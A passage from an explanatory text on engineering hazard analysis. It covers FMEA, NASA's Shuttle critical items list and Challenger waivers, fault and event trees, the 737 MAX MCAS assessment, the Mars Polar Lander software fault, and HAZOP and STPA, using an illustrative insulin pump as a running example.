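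The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. *Criticality analysis*, a page by the training company Quality America, gives an example scale in which an occurrence rank of 2 stands for one failure in 10,000 and a rank of 3 for one in 1,000. Moving from 2 to 3 makes the failure ten times as common but raises the risk priority number by only half. Severity ranks have the same problem, since a death is not twice as bad as a night without automatic dosing. The page also lets users choose their own scale, so a risk priority number of 60 may mean quite different things at different companies.

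Multiplying the scores also lets a good detection score offset a bad severity score. If the team halves the detection score by adding an alarm, the total falls as much as if it had halved the severity, even though the alarm doesn't help a patient who sleeps through it.

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a rating called Action Priority. A team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, but then uses a table to convert the three scores into a high, medium or low priority for further action. The table gives the most weight to severity. This avoids the faulty arithmetic of multiplying the scores, but the scores still depend on the team's judgement. A fatal failure mode can still get a low priority if the team believes, rightly or wrongly, that it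 is rare enough.

### The Shuttle's critical items list

NASA applied FMEA to all the Space Shuttle's flight hardware and to the launch-site equipment that connected to it. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes in detail how this worked. The presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident had called for this independent audit of NASA's safety analyses. *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and all seven people on board died.

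NASA graded each item by the worst effect its failure could have.

| Class | Worst effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, for an item that has a backup |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | Loss of the mission, for an item that has a backup |
| 3 | Anything less |
| 1S | Ground equipment only: failure of a safety monitor that could allow loss of life or vehicle |
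| 2S | Ground equipment only: loss of a vehicle system |

Flight hardware in the first four classes went onto the critical items list if it did not meet the Shuttle's design rules, which required most subsystems to remain safe after a failure. Engineers then had to redesign the item or ask for a waiver. To get a waiver, they wrote a "retention rationale" describing the item's design, test results, planned inspections, and past failures.

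FMEA is good at analyzing single parts with no backup, and it gives maintenance crews a specific reason to inspect them. The orbiter's main landing gear, for example, had one shock strut on each side, and if either broke on landing, NASA would probably lose the vehicle. In the strut's entry, engineers cited fatigue tests and calculations for the hardest landing they expected. They recorded that a nut had failed in drop tests and that they had redesigned it in steel, and they told technicians to check the strut for damage between flights.

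A list of component failures is also a good way to check redundancy, the backups meant to take over when a part fails. NASA required crews to be able to test backup systems between flights and, as far as possible, during them. Its critical items list therefore included items whose condition the crew could not readily check in flight, and backup systems that a single failure could disable under certain conditions. A designer who checked only that a backup existed might have missed both problems.

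However, NASA did not apply FMEA to software or to the Shuttle's primary structure, the frame that carries the loads. It believed the frame was more than strong enough, but the National Research Council doubted that anyone had proved this. NASA also excluded pressure vessels until after the *Challenger* accident. Analysts did not count human error as a cause of failure modes or consider what could go wrong when technicians took parts from one orbiter to complete another, a common practice by 1986.

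### What the waivers left out

The joint that failed on *Challenger* was on the list of component failures. In December 1982, engineers wrote a rationale for continuing to fly with the joint. They pointed out that no joint had failed in three qualification motors, five development motors and ten flight motors, and that 1,076 joints on an older rocket, the Titan III, had passed their tests.

The rationale omitted the differences between the two rockets' joints, a failure during a burst test, and the erosion by hot gas of the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, in the Titan programme and on the second Shuttle flight. Nobody updated it as more damaged O-rings came back from later flights. Some data suggested that temperature affected the erosion, but those responsible considered the analyses inconclusive and left them out, so anyone who read the rationale before the launch would have had no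 reason to worry about temperature.

FMEA had therefore identified the part, but the argument for accepting it, written by the engineers responsible for the design, failed. The National Research Council found that such rationales tended to present evidence that a design was safe and sometimes left out significant evidence against it. NASA had no formal criteria for refusing a waiver, and the auditors found no detailed independent assessment of the engineers' case.

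Hazard analysis should have provided a check. Under NASA's written procedure, safety staff used FMEA as one of many inputs to a broader hazard analysis, which also covered the environment, the crew and planned mission activities. But on a chart of the approval process that the auditors obtained from NASA's Johnson Space Center, hazard analysis was a "dead-end box" that took in information but produced nothing that could affect a waiver. In most of the cases the auditors reviewed, staff had copied the retention rationale into the hazard report. Some engineers thought hazard analysis was a paper exercise that duplicated FMEA, and the auditors thought this criticism had some merit given how NASA was using it.

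NASA also had not updated the hazard analyses of some important subsystems for years, despite design changes or dangerous failures. The auditors gave the example of the 17-inch valves through which propellant flowed from the External Tank to the orbiter.

### A list too long to use

Before the *Challenger* accident, the list had 2,369 items in classes 1 and 1R. By November 1987, NASA estimated that it would have 4,686. The number nearly doubled because NASA had changed the rules for the analysis, not because the Shuttle had become twice as dangerous. Analysts now had to examine every individual component, even where several were identical, and include the pressure vessels. Under the new rules, the count for the pumps and turbines in the main engines rose from eight to 67.

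NASA's managers argued that they should treat every item equally because any failure in these classes could destroy the vehicle. The National Research Council replied that this could make the Shuttle less safe, because senior managers would spend much of their limited time on failures that were very unlikely to happen or to have their worst possible effect. The council compared the Shuttle with nuclear power plants, where analysts typically find several million sequences of events that could melt the core, but only five to ten of them account for 90% of the risk.

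They also noted that 56 class 1 failures had occurred in flight on the orbiter before *Challenger*, and that none had produced the worst effect. This supports their argument that the class alone is a poor guide to risk, but it is weak evidence that such failures are harmless. By the calculation used for the foam strikes in the previous section, 56 nonfatal failures are still consistent with a one-in-20 chance that the next one will be fatal. That figure is an average across very different parts, and failures of a few of them could be much more likely to be fatal.

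In response, NASA devised a ranking procedure and asked each project manager to name the 20 items that posed the greatest risk. The auditors were not satisfied, because the exercise would run at the same time as preparations for the next flight and might not influence those preparations.

Most of the 159 changes that NASA decided it had to make before flying again after *Challenger* came from concerns that engineers already had from earlier flights and other studies. Engineers recorded FMEA or hazard analysis as the original source of only one of the 23 changes to the main engines and four of the 48 to the orbiter. NASA and its contractors explained that FMEA had been most useful years before, during the Shuttle's design, and that finding few new problems when they repeated it confirmed that the design was sound. The auditors accepted the explanation, but concluded that NASA might be overstating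 the importance of repeating the analysis while paying too little attention to its results.

The Department of Defense had already written in 1980 that the main criticism of FMECA was probably its "limited use in improving designs", which it blamed on analyses done too late or in isolation from the designers. After *Challenger*, one contractor's analysts were still working from old drawings and telephoning engineers whenever they suspected that a part had changed.

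### Combinations and interactions

The National Research Council also found that NASA's analysts concentrated on single failures and gave much less attention to several failures occurring together in different parts of the vehicle. This is hard to correct within FMEA because there are so many combinations. By 2003 the critical items list had 5,396 entries, which can form about 14.6 million pairs and 26 billion groups of three. No team could write a worksheet row for each, and FMEA has no procedure for picking out the few combinations that matter.

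NASA had made some attempts to look beyond a single worksheet. In 1978 it carried out a one-time study of critical functions that included certain multiple failures and chains of failures. NASA also traced how a hardware failure in the orbiter, the tank, the engines or the boosters could affect the element next to it, but this analysis still started from failed hardware.

Many dangerous interactions do not begin with a component failure. The uneaten meal does not fit any row of the worksheet, and the usual ground rules make analysts more likely to omit it, because assuming that all inputs are normal means assuming that the patient ate. Listing more parts, or dividing them more finely, would not add the meal to the worksheet.

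The Shuttle programme later cut back the work that might have caught such problems. As of 2001, it no longer required Boeing, the contractor that did much of its hazard analysis, to analyse hazards across the whole Shuttle, and Boeing looked only at individual subsystems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the critical items process could not make up for this, because it was designed to work upwards from components. An analyst who studied only the External Tank could record a lost piece of foam as a small loss of insulation, because the wing it might hit was part of the orbiter, which someone else analysed.

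The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found problems with the list itself. Of its 5,396 entries, 4,222 were in classes 1 and 1R, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA had left more than 36% of the waivers, or over 1,160, unreviewed for the previous ten years.

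## How do analysts work backwards from a catastrophe to its causes?

By working backwards, analysts can find causes that a list of component failures leaves out, but they first need a list of unwanted outcomes. Aircraft manufacturers produce this list with a functional hazard assessment.

### Listing functions and grading their loss

A function is something the aircraft has to do, such as slow down after landing or show the pilots their altitude. Analysts list the functions of the whole aircraft, then of each system. For each function, they ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it or performed it wrongly, for example by showing a false altitude. They can do this before anyone has chosen any parts, so the answers can still shape the design.

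The engineering body SAE International describes the procedure in its standard ARP4761A, issued in December 2023. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts SAE's methods as one way of meeting its safety rules. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's circular guiding manufacturers through those rules, calls each harmful answer a "failure condition". A failure condition is close to a hazard as defined earlier, except that a failure or an error must contribute to it. Errors include mistakes in requirements, so the rule that makes the insulin controller finish every meal dose could count as one.

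Analysts then grade each condition, and the grade sets how rare it has to be.

| Severity | Worst effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
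| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The limit applies to each condition separately. If an aircraft had 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, one of them would occur about once in 10 million flight hours.

A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA expects designers to assume that any one part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is. It makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it.

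A functional hazard assessment for the insulin system might begin like this. (All figures for the system are again illustrative.)

| Function | If the system loses it | If the system performs it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Measure glucose | The controller has no reading and stops dosing | A high reading leads to an overdose, a low one to no insulin |
| Deliver insulin | No insulin for many hours | Insulin delivered while glucose is low |
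| Wake the patient when glucose is low | Nobody notices the low | False alarms teach the patient to ignore the sounder |

The manufacturer couldn't use the aviation scale unchanged, because a pump that kills its only user would not count as catastrophic. But the aviation approach does correct one grade from the previous section's component worksheet, where a failed alarm sounder was graded negligible because everything else was working. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition in its own right and expects manufacturers to grade it major unless they can show otherwise, because the crew is less able to cope with a fault they haven't been warned about.

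### Building a fault tree

For each serious condition, analysts work out how it could come about. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), the first edition of the circular, called this the "how could it happen" approach. Analysts usually draw it as a fault tree. They write the unwanted event at the top and its immediate causes below it, then keep adding the causes of each cause until they reach events simple enough that they can estimate their probability.

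Gates join one level of the tree to the next. Any one event under an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while the events under an AND gate must all happen together. Here is a small tree for an overdose while the patient is asleep, with the original one-sensor design.

- Overdose while asleep (AND)
  - The pump delivers more insulin than the patient needs (OR)
    - The sensor reads far too high
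    - The patient announced a meal and did not eat it
    - The motor keeps running after the dose is complete
  - Nothing wakes the patient in time (OR)
    - The sensor reads far too high, so the alarm does not go off
    - The sounder is dead
    - The patient sleeps through the alarm

A cut set is any combination of causes that is enough to produce the top event. Pairing each cause in the first branch with each cause in the second gives nine combinations, but some include unnecessary causes. A cut set is minimal if removing any one of its causes leaves a combination that is no longer enough to produce the top event.

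Analysts find the minimal cut sets with algebra, writing OR as addition and AND as multiplication. Let S stand for the sensor fault, M for the uneaten meal, R for the running motor, D for the dead sounder and P for the patient sleeping through the alarm. Then

(S + M + R) × (S + D + P) = S + MD + MP + RD + RP

S times S is just S, because both are the same event. Every other combination that contains S drops out, because S alone is enough to cause the catastrophe. That leaves five minimal cut sets.

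Suppose the sensor reads far too high on one night in 1,000, and the patient leaves an announced meal uneaten on one night in 500. Suppose also that the sounder is dead on one night in 1,000, and the patient sleeps through one alarm in ten. Assuming eight-hour nights, the motor figures from the previous section give a runaway motor on 1.6 nights in a million.

| Minimal cut set | Overdoses per million nights |
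|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | 1,000 |
| Uneaten meal, patient sleeps through the alarm | 200 |
| Uneaten meal, dead sounder | 2 |
| Running motor, patient sleeps through the alarm | 0.16 |
| Running motor, dead sounder | 0.0016 |

The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set, then adds up the rows to get about 1,202 overdoses per million nights. This sum is very slightly too high because it counts a night twice if two of the combinations occur, but the difference is negligible at probabilities this small.

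The sensor fault can satisfy the AND gate alone because it causes both of the gate's inputs. A designer who treated the alarm as a backup for the dose calculation would have counted two layers of protection when there was only one. A rule like the FAA's ban on single failures would disqualify the design before anyone calculated probabilities.

A fault tree can also improve FMEA, the search through the parts list. Analysts who use FMEA tend to cover only the main ways each part fails, and the FAA recommends fault trees to help find where a more obscure failure could defeat a safeguard. The FAA's example is an intermittent short circuit in the path of a signal that a monitor is supposed to check.

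The probability that the sounder is dead depends on how often somebody tests it. One FAA criterion for hidden failures that could contribute to a catastrophe is that the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden should not exceed 1 in 1,000. A sounder with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per night would reach that limit after ten nights, so the pump would need to test it at least every ten nights.

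### When two failures share a cause

The obvious remedy for the sensor is a second one. If the controller and the alarm both use whichever reading is lower, the sensors can cause an overdose only when both read far too high on the same night. If each does so on one night in 1,000, independently of the other, the probability is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one night in a million.

Multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities is valid only if a fault in one sensor doesn't make a fault in the other more likely. But both may fail from a single cause, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, two sensors from the same factory may contain the same bad batch of chemicals. A patient may also calibrate both from a single finger-prick, and a trace of sugar on that finger would make both read too high.

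If 5% of each sensor's faults come from a cause that affects both sensors, the sum has two parts:

- Shared faults: 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 in a million
- Separate faults on the same night: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.9 in a million

The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the figure for independent sensors. Across 100,000 patients, that means about 1,860 such nights a year instead of about 37.

A third sensor of the same kind would barely help. It would remove nearly all of the 0.9 from independent faults but leave the 50 from shared causes, since a bad batch or a sugary finger would affect all three sensors. The manufacturer would do better to use a second sensor that works on a different principle and have the patient calibrate it separately. The 5% is invented, and a real manufacturer would struggle to measure it because double faults are rare and may look like two unrelated complaints.

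In aviation, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two sensors with a common weakness could fail the single-failure test together. Its list of possible common causes includes spilled fluids, loss of power, maintenance errors and a sensor that supplies data to several systems.

SAE's procedure has three searches for single causes that could affect several parts at once. In a zonal analysis, engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and look for anything that could affect everything in that compartment, such as a burst pipe. In a particular risks analysis, they consider events that could damage several systems at once, such as a bird strike or a bursting turbine. In a common mode analysis, they check duplicated parts for a weakness that all the copies share, such as a faulty resistor in every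 flight computer.

### Event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree shows how an event could happen but not what happens next, so analysts use an event tree to trace the consequences. They start with one event and take each safeguard in turn, splitting the tree into two branches according to whether the safeguard works.

If a tube blocks on one night in 100, there will be 10,000 blockages in a million nights. The sounder fails on ten of those nights. On the other 9,990 it sounds, and the patient wakes and changes the tube 8,991 times but sleeps through the alarm 999 times. The patient therefore goes without insulin until morning on 1,009 nights, and the alarm sounded on all but ten of them. A louder alarm, or one that also rings a relative's phone, would prevent far more of these nights than a more reliable sounder.

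The component analyses for the Shuttle did not trace effects far enough to show chains like this. A member of the National Research Council's audit committee looked at what would happen if a failed separator let hydrogen into the orbiter's water supply. NASA's analysts had listed poorer performance from an evaporator used for cooling and less room to store water. They left out the possibility that the evaporators would shut down altogether between 140,000 and 100,000 feet, and what that would do to the rest of the cooling system.

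A bow-tie diagram shows a hazard in the middle of the page, with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. Analysts mark safeguards across the lines to show which ones prevent the hazard and which ones limit the harm afterwards. Managers usually find a bow-tie easier to read than a full fault tree. But a simple bow-tie has no AND gates, and unless somebody labels the safeguards carefully, it can hide that two of them depend on the same sensor.

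### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers combine event trees and fault trees in a probabilistic risk assessment of a whole plant. They use an event tree to set out what could follow a broken pipe or a loss of power, and they use fault trees to estimate the probability that each safeguard will fail when needed.

The assessment has to answer three questions about every scenario: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The National Research Council wrote the total risk as the set of all the answers,

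R = {⟨sᵢ, lᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

where sᵢ is a scenario, lᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ the damage. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace this definition to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Garrick later served for five months on the council's Shuttle committee.

Analysts can then rank the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, add up the frequencies of all scenarios at or above it. The result is a curve showing how often to expect an accident at least that bad. The curve separates hazards that the military standard groups in category 1. If kinked tubes killed ten patients a year, one at a time, and a faulty software update killed 1,000 patients once in 500 years, the curve would show about ten accidents a year with at least one death, and 0.002 a year with at least 1,000 deaths.

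A typical nuclear assessment contains millions of sequences, but only 20 to 50 contribute significantly to the risk, according to the National Research Council. Analysts study those few exhaustively for ways to make the plant safer. The council suggested that NASA could similarly drop any scenario that contributed less than 0.01% of the total risk. This is sensible for a single scenario, but analysts need to be careful when there are millions, because 1,000 scenarios just below the cut-off would together contribute almost 10% of the risk.

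### The dispute over the numbers

NASA officials told the council's committee that the agency had decided early in the Apollo programme not to use numerical probabilities in its decisions, apparently because it lacked a large body of failure statistics. This worry was reasonable, because the Shuttle had flown successfully only 24 times before *Challenger*. By the calculation used earlier for foam strikes, 24 safe flights are consistent with a chance of up to about 12% of losing the next one.

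No one can check the aviation target by flying either. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophic condition occurs less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without it. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them. Analysts therefore have to use a model to calculate probabilities this small, and the results are small mostly because the analysts multiply probabilities that they believe to be independent.

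The National Research Council replied that the flight record was not the only evidence. Engineers also have bench tests, data on similar parts and physical models of how a part fails. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating an estimate as evidence arrives, lets them combine all of it:

P(λ | data) ∝ P(λ) × P(data | λ)

Here λ is the failure rate. The first term on the right is what the engineers believed about the rate before seeing the new data, and the second is how well each possible rate explains that data. The result is a curve whose width shows how much doubt remains. If the curve lies almost entirely in the safe range, the vehicle can fly. If it lies mostly in the unsafe range, engineers should change the design. If it covers both, they need more tests. The council added that managers should not ask the experts to settle the remaining doubt by judgement, because the curve already includes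 everything the experts know.

In the insulin tree, sensor faults still cause between one and 51 overdoses per million nights after a second sensor is added, depending on how many faults the sensors share. Uneaten meals cause about 200, so they remain the first thing to fix unless the sensors share about a fifth of their faults or more. The manufacturer can act on that ranking without knowing the exact share, but it should not promise a regulator that the sensors will fail together only once in a million nights.

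The council conceded that engineers cannot rigorously quantify everything that affects safety, and recommended the method to show managers the main contributors to risk, not to make decisions for them. It also objected when NASA proposed to judge the method by comparing a few trial assessments with the existing component analyses. Even if the trials found no new hazards, they might have improved the decisions NASA had already made about known ones.

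Regulators have mostly settled on using both fixed requirements and probabilities. The FAA warns that data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, and that a calculation alone generally cannot show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. If manufacturers cannot confirm an important assumption, the FAA asks them to add a margin or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption. Touzet and colleagues found both fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they compared, including nuclear power, finance and submarines.

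The FAA does not ask manufacturers for the probability that a flight crew will make a mistake, because it does not consider this feasible to calculate. Manufacturers must instead judge whether pilots can reasonably be expected to notice a fault and respond in time. If so, manufacturers may assume in the analysis that the pilots succeed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made such a judgement about the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor on the fuselage showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches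 on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights one sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

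The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the company had considered MCAS activating by mistake, even to the full extent of its authority over the tail. Boeing classified this hazard as "major". The FAA's current table allows a major condition to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not cover major conditions.

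The grade depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed they would notice the nose dropping, the control column getting heavier or the trim wheel turning beside them, then pull back and correct the trim at once, without exceptional skill or strength. If the tail kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out a memorised procedure, which included switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

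Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers directly moved the simulated tail at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have, and the pilots coped. The engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading, because they wanted to study the response to the movement whatever its cause. In a real aircraft, a false reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, and warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator sessions included none of these, and neither did the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots assessed the hazard in the simulator again, and Boeing left the grade unchanged.

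The Lion Air crew faced all these warnings while the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered each movement, but only partly towards the end. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before the crash the electric trim was working again, and the nose went down once more.

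The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had survived the same fault. The captain used the cut-out switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return, switched them off again and completed the flight using manual trim. The response Boeing had in mind was therefore possible, but this flight doesn't show that an airline could count on it. The NTSB found that the three crews all responded differently and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB statement that the board was examining those assumptions, not the pilots' actions.

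Boeing's engineers considered unintended MCAS activation separately from its cause, and so lost the most important information. A fault tree for the activation leads back to a false sensor reading within a few steps. Tracing the effects of that reading forward shows that it also sets off the stick shaker and other warnings, so the crew has much more to deal with than a moving trim wheel. Like the insulin sensor, the sensor on the 737 MAX could both cause the danger and weaken the safeguard against it, which was the crew's attention.

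The NTSB asked the FAA for changes that went beyond MCAS. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), these included better methods for checking what manufacturers assume about pilots, and a review of the same assumptions on most other passenger aircraft. In its 2024 circular, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise each warning, and to consider what happens if they respond wrongly or not at all. It still lets manufacturers treat the response as successful if the warnings seem recognisable and the workload is not excessive, so the severity grade can still depend on a judgement about how crews will respond.

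According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board that reviewed the 737 asked for a top-down assessment to verify that Boeing's bottom-up analysis had covered combinations of failures in the speed trim system and the spoilers, the panels on the wings that reduce lift.

### Events that nobody writes down

Boeing had at least put MCAS activation on its list and could have reconsidered the grade. If an event is not on the list, nobody builds a tree for it. The FAA says a complete list depends on "experienced engineering judgment", which SAE's procedure cannot replace.

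Listing functions leaves predictable gaps. A pump's battery may catch fire and burn the patient while the pump still measures, calculates and delivers correctly, so no function has failed. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to examine separately any equipment that is dangerous in itself, such as batteries, pressure bottles and chemical containers. A team that imagines one patient in one bedroom may also overlook the possibility that thousands of pumps overdose their users on the same night. Its causes would include the manufacturer's software update system, which would not appear in a tree for a single patient.

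Analysts can also miss causes below the top event, and nothing in the calculation shows that they are missing. The overdose tree in this section has no branch for a patient who fills the pump with double-strength insulin, so the total of 1,202 overdoses per million nights includes none caused by that mistake.

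## How are hazards found when every part works as designed?

A fault tree can include the right event and still not prevent it. This happened with NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land on 3 December 1999 and never made contact. The Special Review Board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, had little to work with because the lander sent no data on its way down. The Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) nevertheless concludes that the software probably shut down the descent engines while the lander was still in the air. The Board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt about this one. If the Board was right, the lander crashed even though no part had broken.

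The lander's three legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg detected contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within about 50 milliseconds of the first contact, because their thrust could otherwise tip the lander over.

The jolt of unfolding could also set off a sensor. In most tests this false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, which was long enough to cause trouble:

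1. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two.
2. The signal stopped, but the software kept the record of a touchdown.
3. At 40 metres the software checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that still signalled contact. By then they all correctly showed no contact, so they passed.
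4. The software now had a recorded touchdown from a sensor it had classed as healthy, and it shut down the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22. Engineers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, added a line of code that cleared the old record. In two tests, they also unfolded the new lander's legs in a chamber that reproduced Martian conditions. One leg in the first test and two in the second gave false signals that would have made the uncorrected software shut down the engines.

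The engineers had known about the false signals. Leveson and Thomas write that the software requirements left them out. According to the investigators, the software was required to ignore such signals, but the requirement did not describe what the legs would do, and the programmers did not allow for it. Testing did not expose the mistake. According to Young, in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the touchdown sensors had faulty wiring during the system test, and the team did not repeat the test.

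After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, that September, JPL had one more chance to find the error. It asked more than 50 of its senior engineers to build a fault tree for the coming landing. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but the engineers were satisfied when the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. The software did not behave as its designers intended, so their description did not reveal the error.

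After the loss, another fault tree led reviewers to read the code, and they found a second error. The lander was supposed to switch to its backup receiver if it received nothing from Earth for a set time. But the countdown could not finish until a command had arrived through the main receiver, so the lander would never switch if that receiver had failed during the descent. Earlier tests had missed this because the testers sent a command after every simulated landing. The Board suggested that future teams build the fault tree before planning their tests, so they know which cases to try.

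In slides that discuss the lander, INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, calls dangers that involve no failure "unsafe but not unreliable." Two methods can help analysts find them. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks how each part of a process could depart from what its designers intended. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts ask when each command in the system would be dangerous.

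### HAZOP and its guide words

Engineers developed HAZOP in the 1960s, and it became a standard method in the chemical industry. A team of designers and operators divides a drawing of the plant into sections called nodes, such as the pipe between a tank and a reactor. For each node, the team agrees on what should happen there and lists the quantities that matter, such as flow, pressure and temperature.

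The team then combines each quantity with a set of guide words, usually "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". For "more flow", for example, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what safeguards are in place. If the safeguards seem too weak, someone takes on improving them.

In the insulin system, one node is the tube from the pump to the patient's body. It should carry insulin in one direction, at the rate the controller orders. Two entries for it might look like this. (All details and figures for the system are again illustrative.)

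| | More flow | Reverse flow |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes | The motor keeps running; an air bubble in the insulin cartridge expands as an aircraft climbs | The bubble shrinks as the aircraft descends; the patient lies on the place where the tube enters the body |
| Consequences | The patient gets insulin that the controller did not order, and glucose may fall too low | The patient gets less insulin than the controller has counted; blood may enter the tube, clot and block it |
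| Existing safeguards | Low-glucose alarm | Blockage alarm, but only after a clot has formed |
| Action | Add a valve that opens only when the motor runs | Add a one-way valve near the body |

Even a tiny bubble could matter. When the air pressure in a cabin drops by a quarter, a bubble expands by a third, so a bubble of 0.03 millilitres pushes out 0.01 millilitres of insulin. That is one unit at the usual strength, which lowers this patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre. The controller does not count the extra unit because it adds up only the doses it has ordered. An analyst working through the parts list would probably have covered the runaway motor, but could easily have missed a bubble that pushes insulin out while the motor is stopped.

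The method takes a lot of meeting time. Five nodes, four quantities and seven guide words make 140 combinations, and discussing each for ten minutes would take the whole team more than 23 hours. Teams skip combinations that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", but a large plant has far more than five nodes.

The team's choice of nodes also affects which hazards it finds. When a patient announces a meal but doesn't eat it, nothing unusual happens in the tube. The team would find this case only if it treated the meal announcement as a separate node, where it could combine the guide word "no" with "food eaten". Engineers who study software therefore often apply guide words to messages and decisions as well as to pipes.

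### The first two steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed STPA to deal with accidents that can happen without a failure. She and Thomas treat safety as a problem of control. For example, something or somebody has to keep an aircraft a minimum distance from other aircraft. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, whether because a part broke or because the system gave a command that was wrong in the circumstances.

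In the first step, analysts list the losses and hazards, as they would before building a fault tree. They also set the system's boundary. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws it around what the designers can change. By that rule, the insulin system includes its dosing rules but not whether the patient eats dinner.

In the second step, they draw a control structure, which is a diagram showing who or what gives commands to what, and the information that comes back. It includes people and organisations as well as machines. For the insulin system, it would include at least these three loops.

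| Who or what gives commands | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Announce a meal; turn automatic dosing on or off | Readings, alarms, symptoms |
| The controller | Deliver insulin; stop delivering it | Glucose readings, the pump's record of doses |
| The manufacturer | Change the dosing rules in a software update | Complaints, returned pumps |

Including the manufacturer gives analysts a reason to ask about a faulty update sent to thousands of pumps.

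The person or machine that gives the commands needs a rule for choosing them and a picture of the current situation, called the process model in STPA. Thomas (2024), in an introduction to the method, also calls the contents of this model "beliefs". In a computer, a belief is a stored value, such as the latest glucose reading.

People can also form a false picture if they lack feedback. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in which pilots kept breaking the pedals, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked longer and harder. The better solution was to change the software so that pilots could feel the stop. Stronger pedals would have hidden the problem, and retraining would have wrongly treated the pilots as its cause.

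### When a command becomes unsafe

In the third step, analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. Thomas (2013) lists four ways. The system may fail to give a command needed for safety, or give one that is unsafe. It may also give a command at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. The table applies all four to "deliver insulin", with separate rows for too early, too late, too long and too short.

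| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller orders no insulin all night while glucose is high | No insulin for many hours |
| Given | The controller orders insulin while glucose is low | Insulin delivered while glucose is low |
| Too early | The controller starts a meal dose before food has raised a low glucose level | Insulin delivered while glucose is low |
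| Too late | The controller waits until morning to restart insulin after a brief low | No insulin for many hours |
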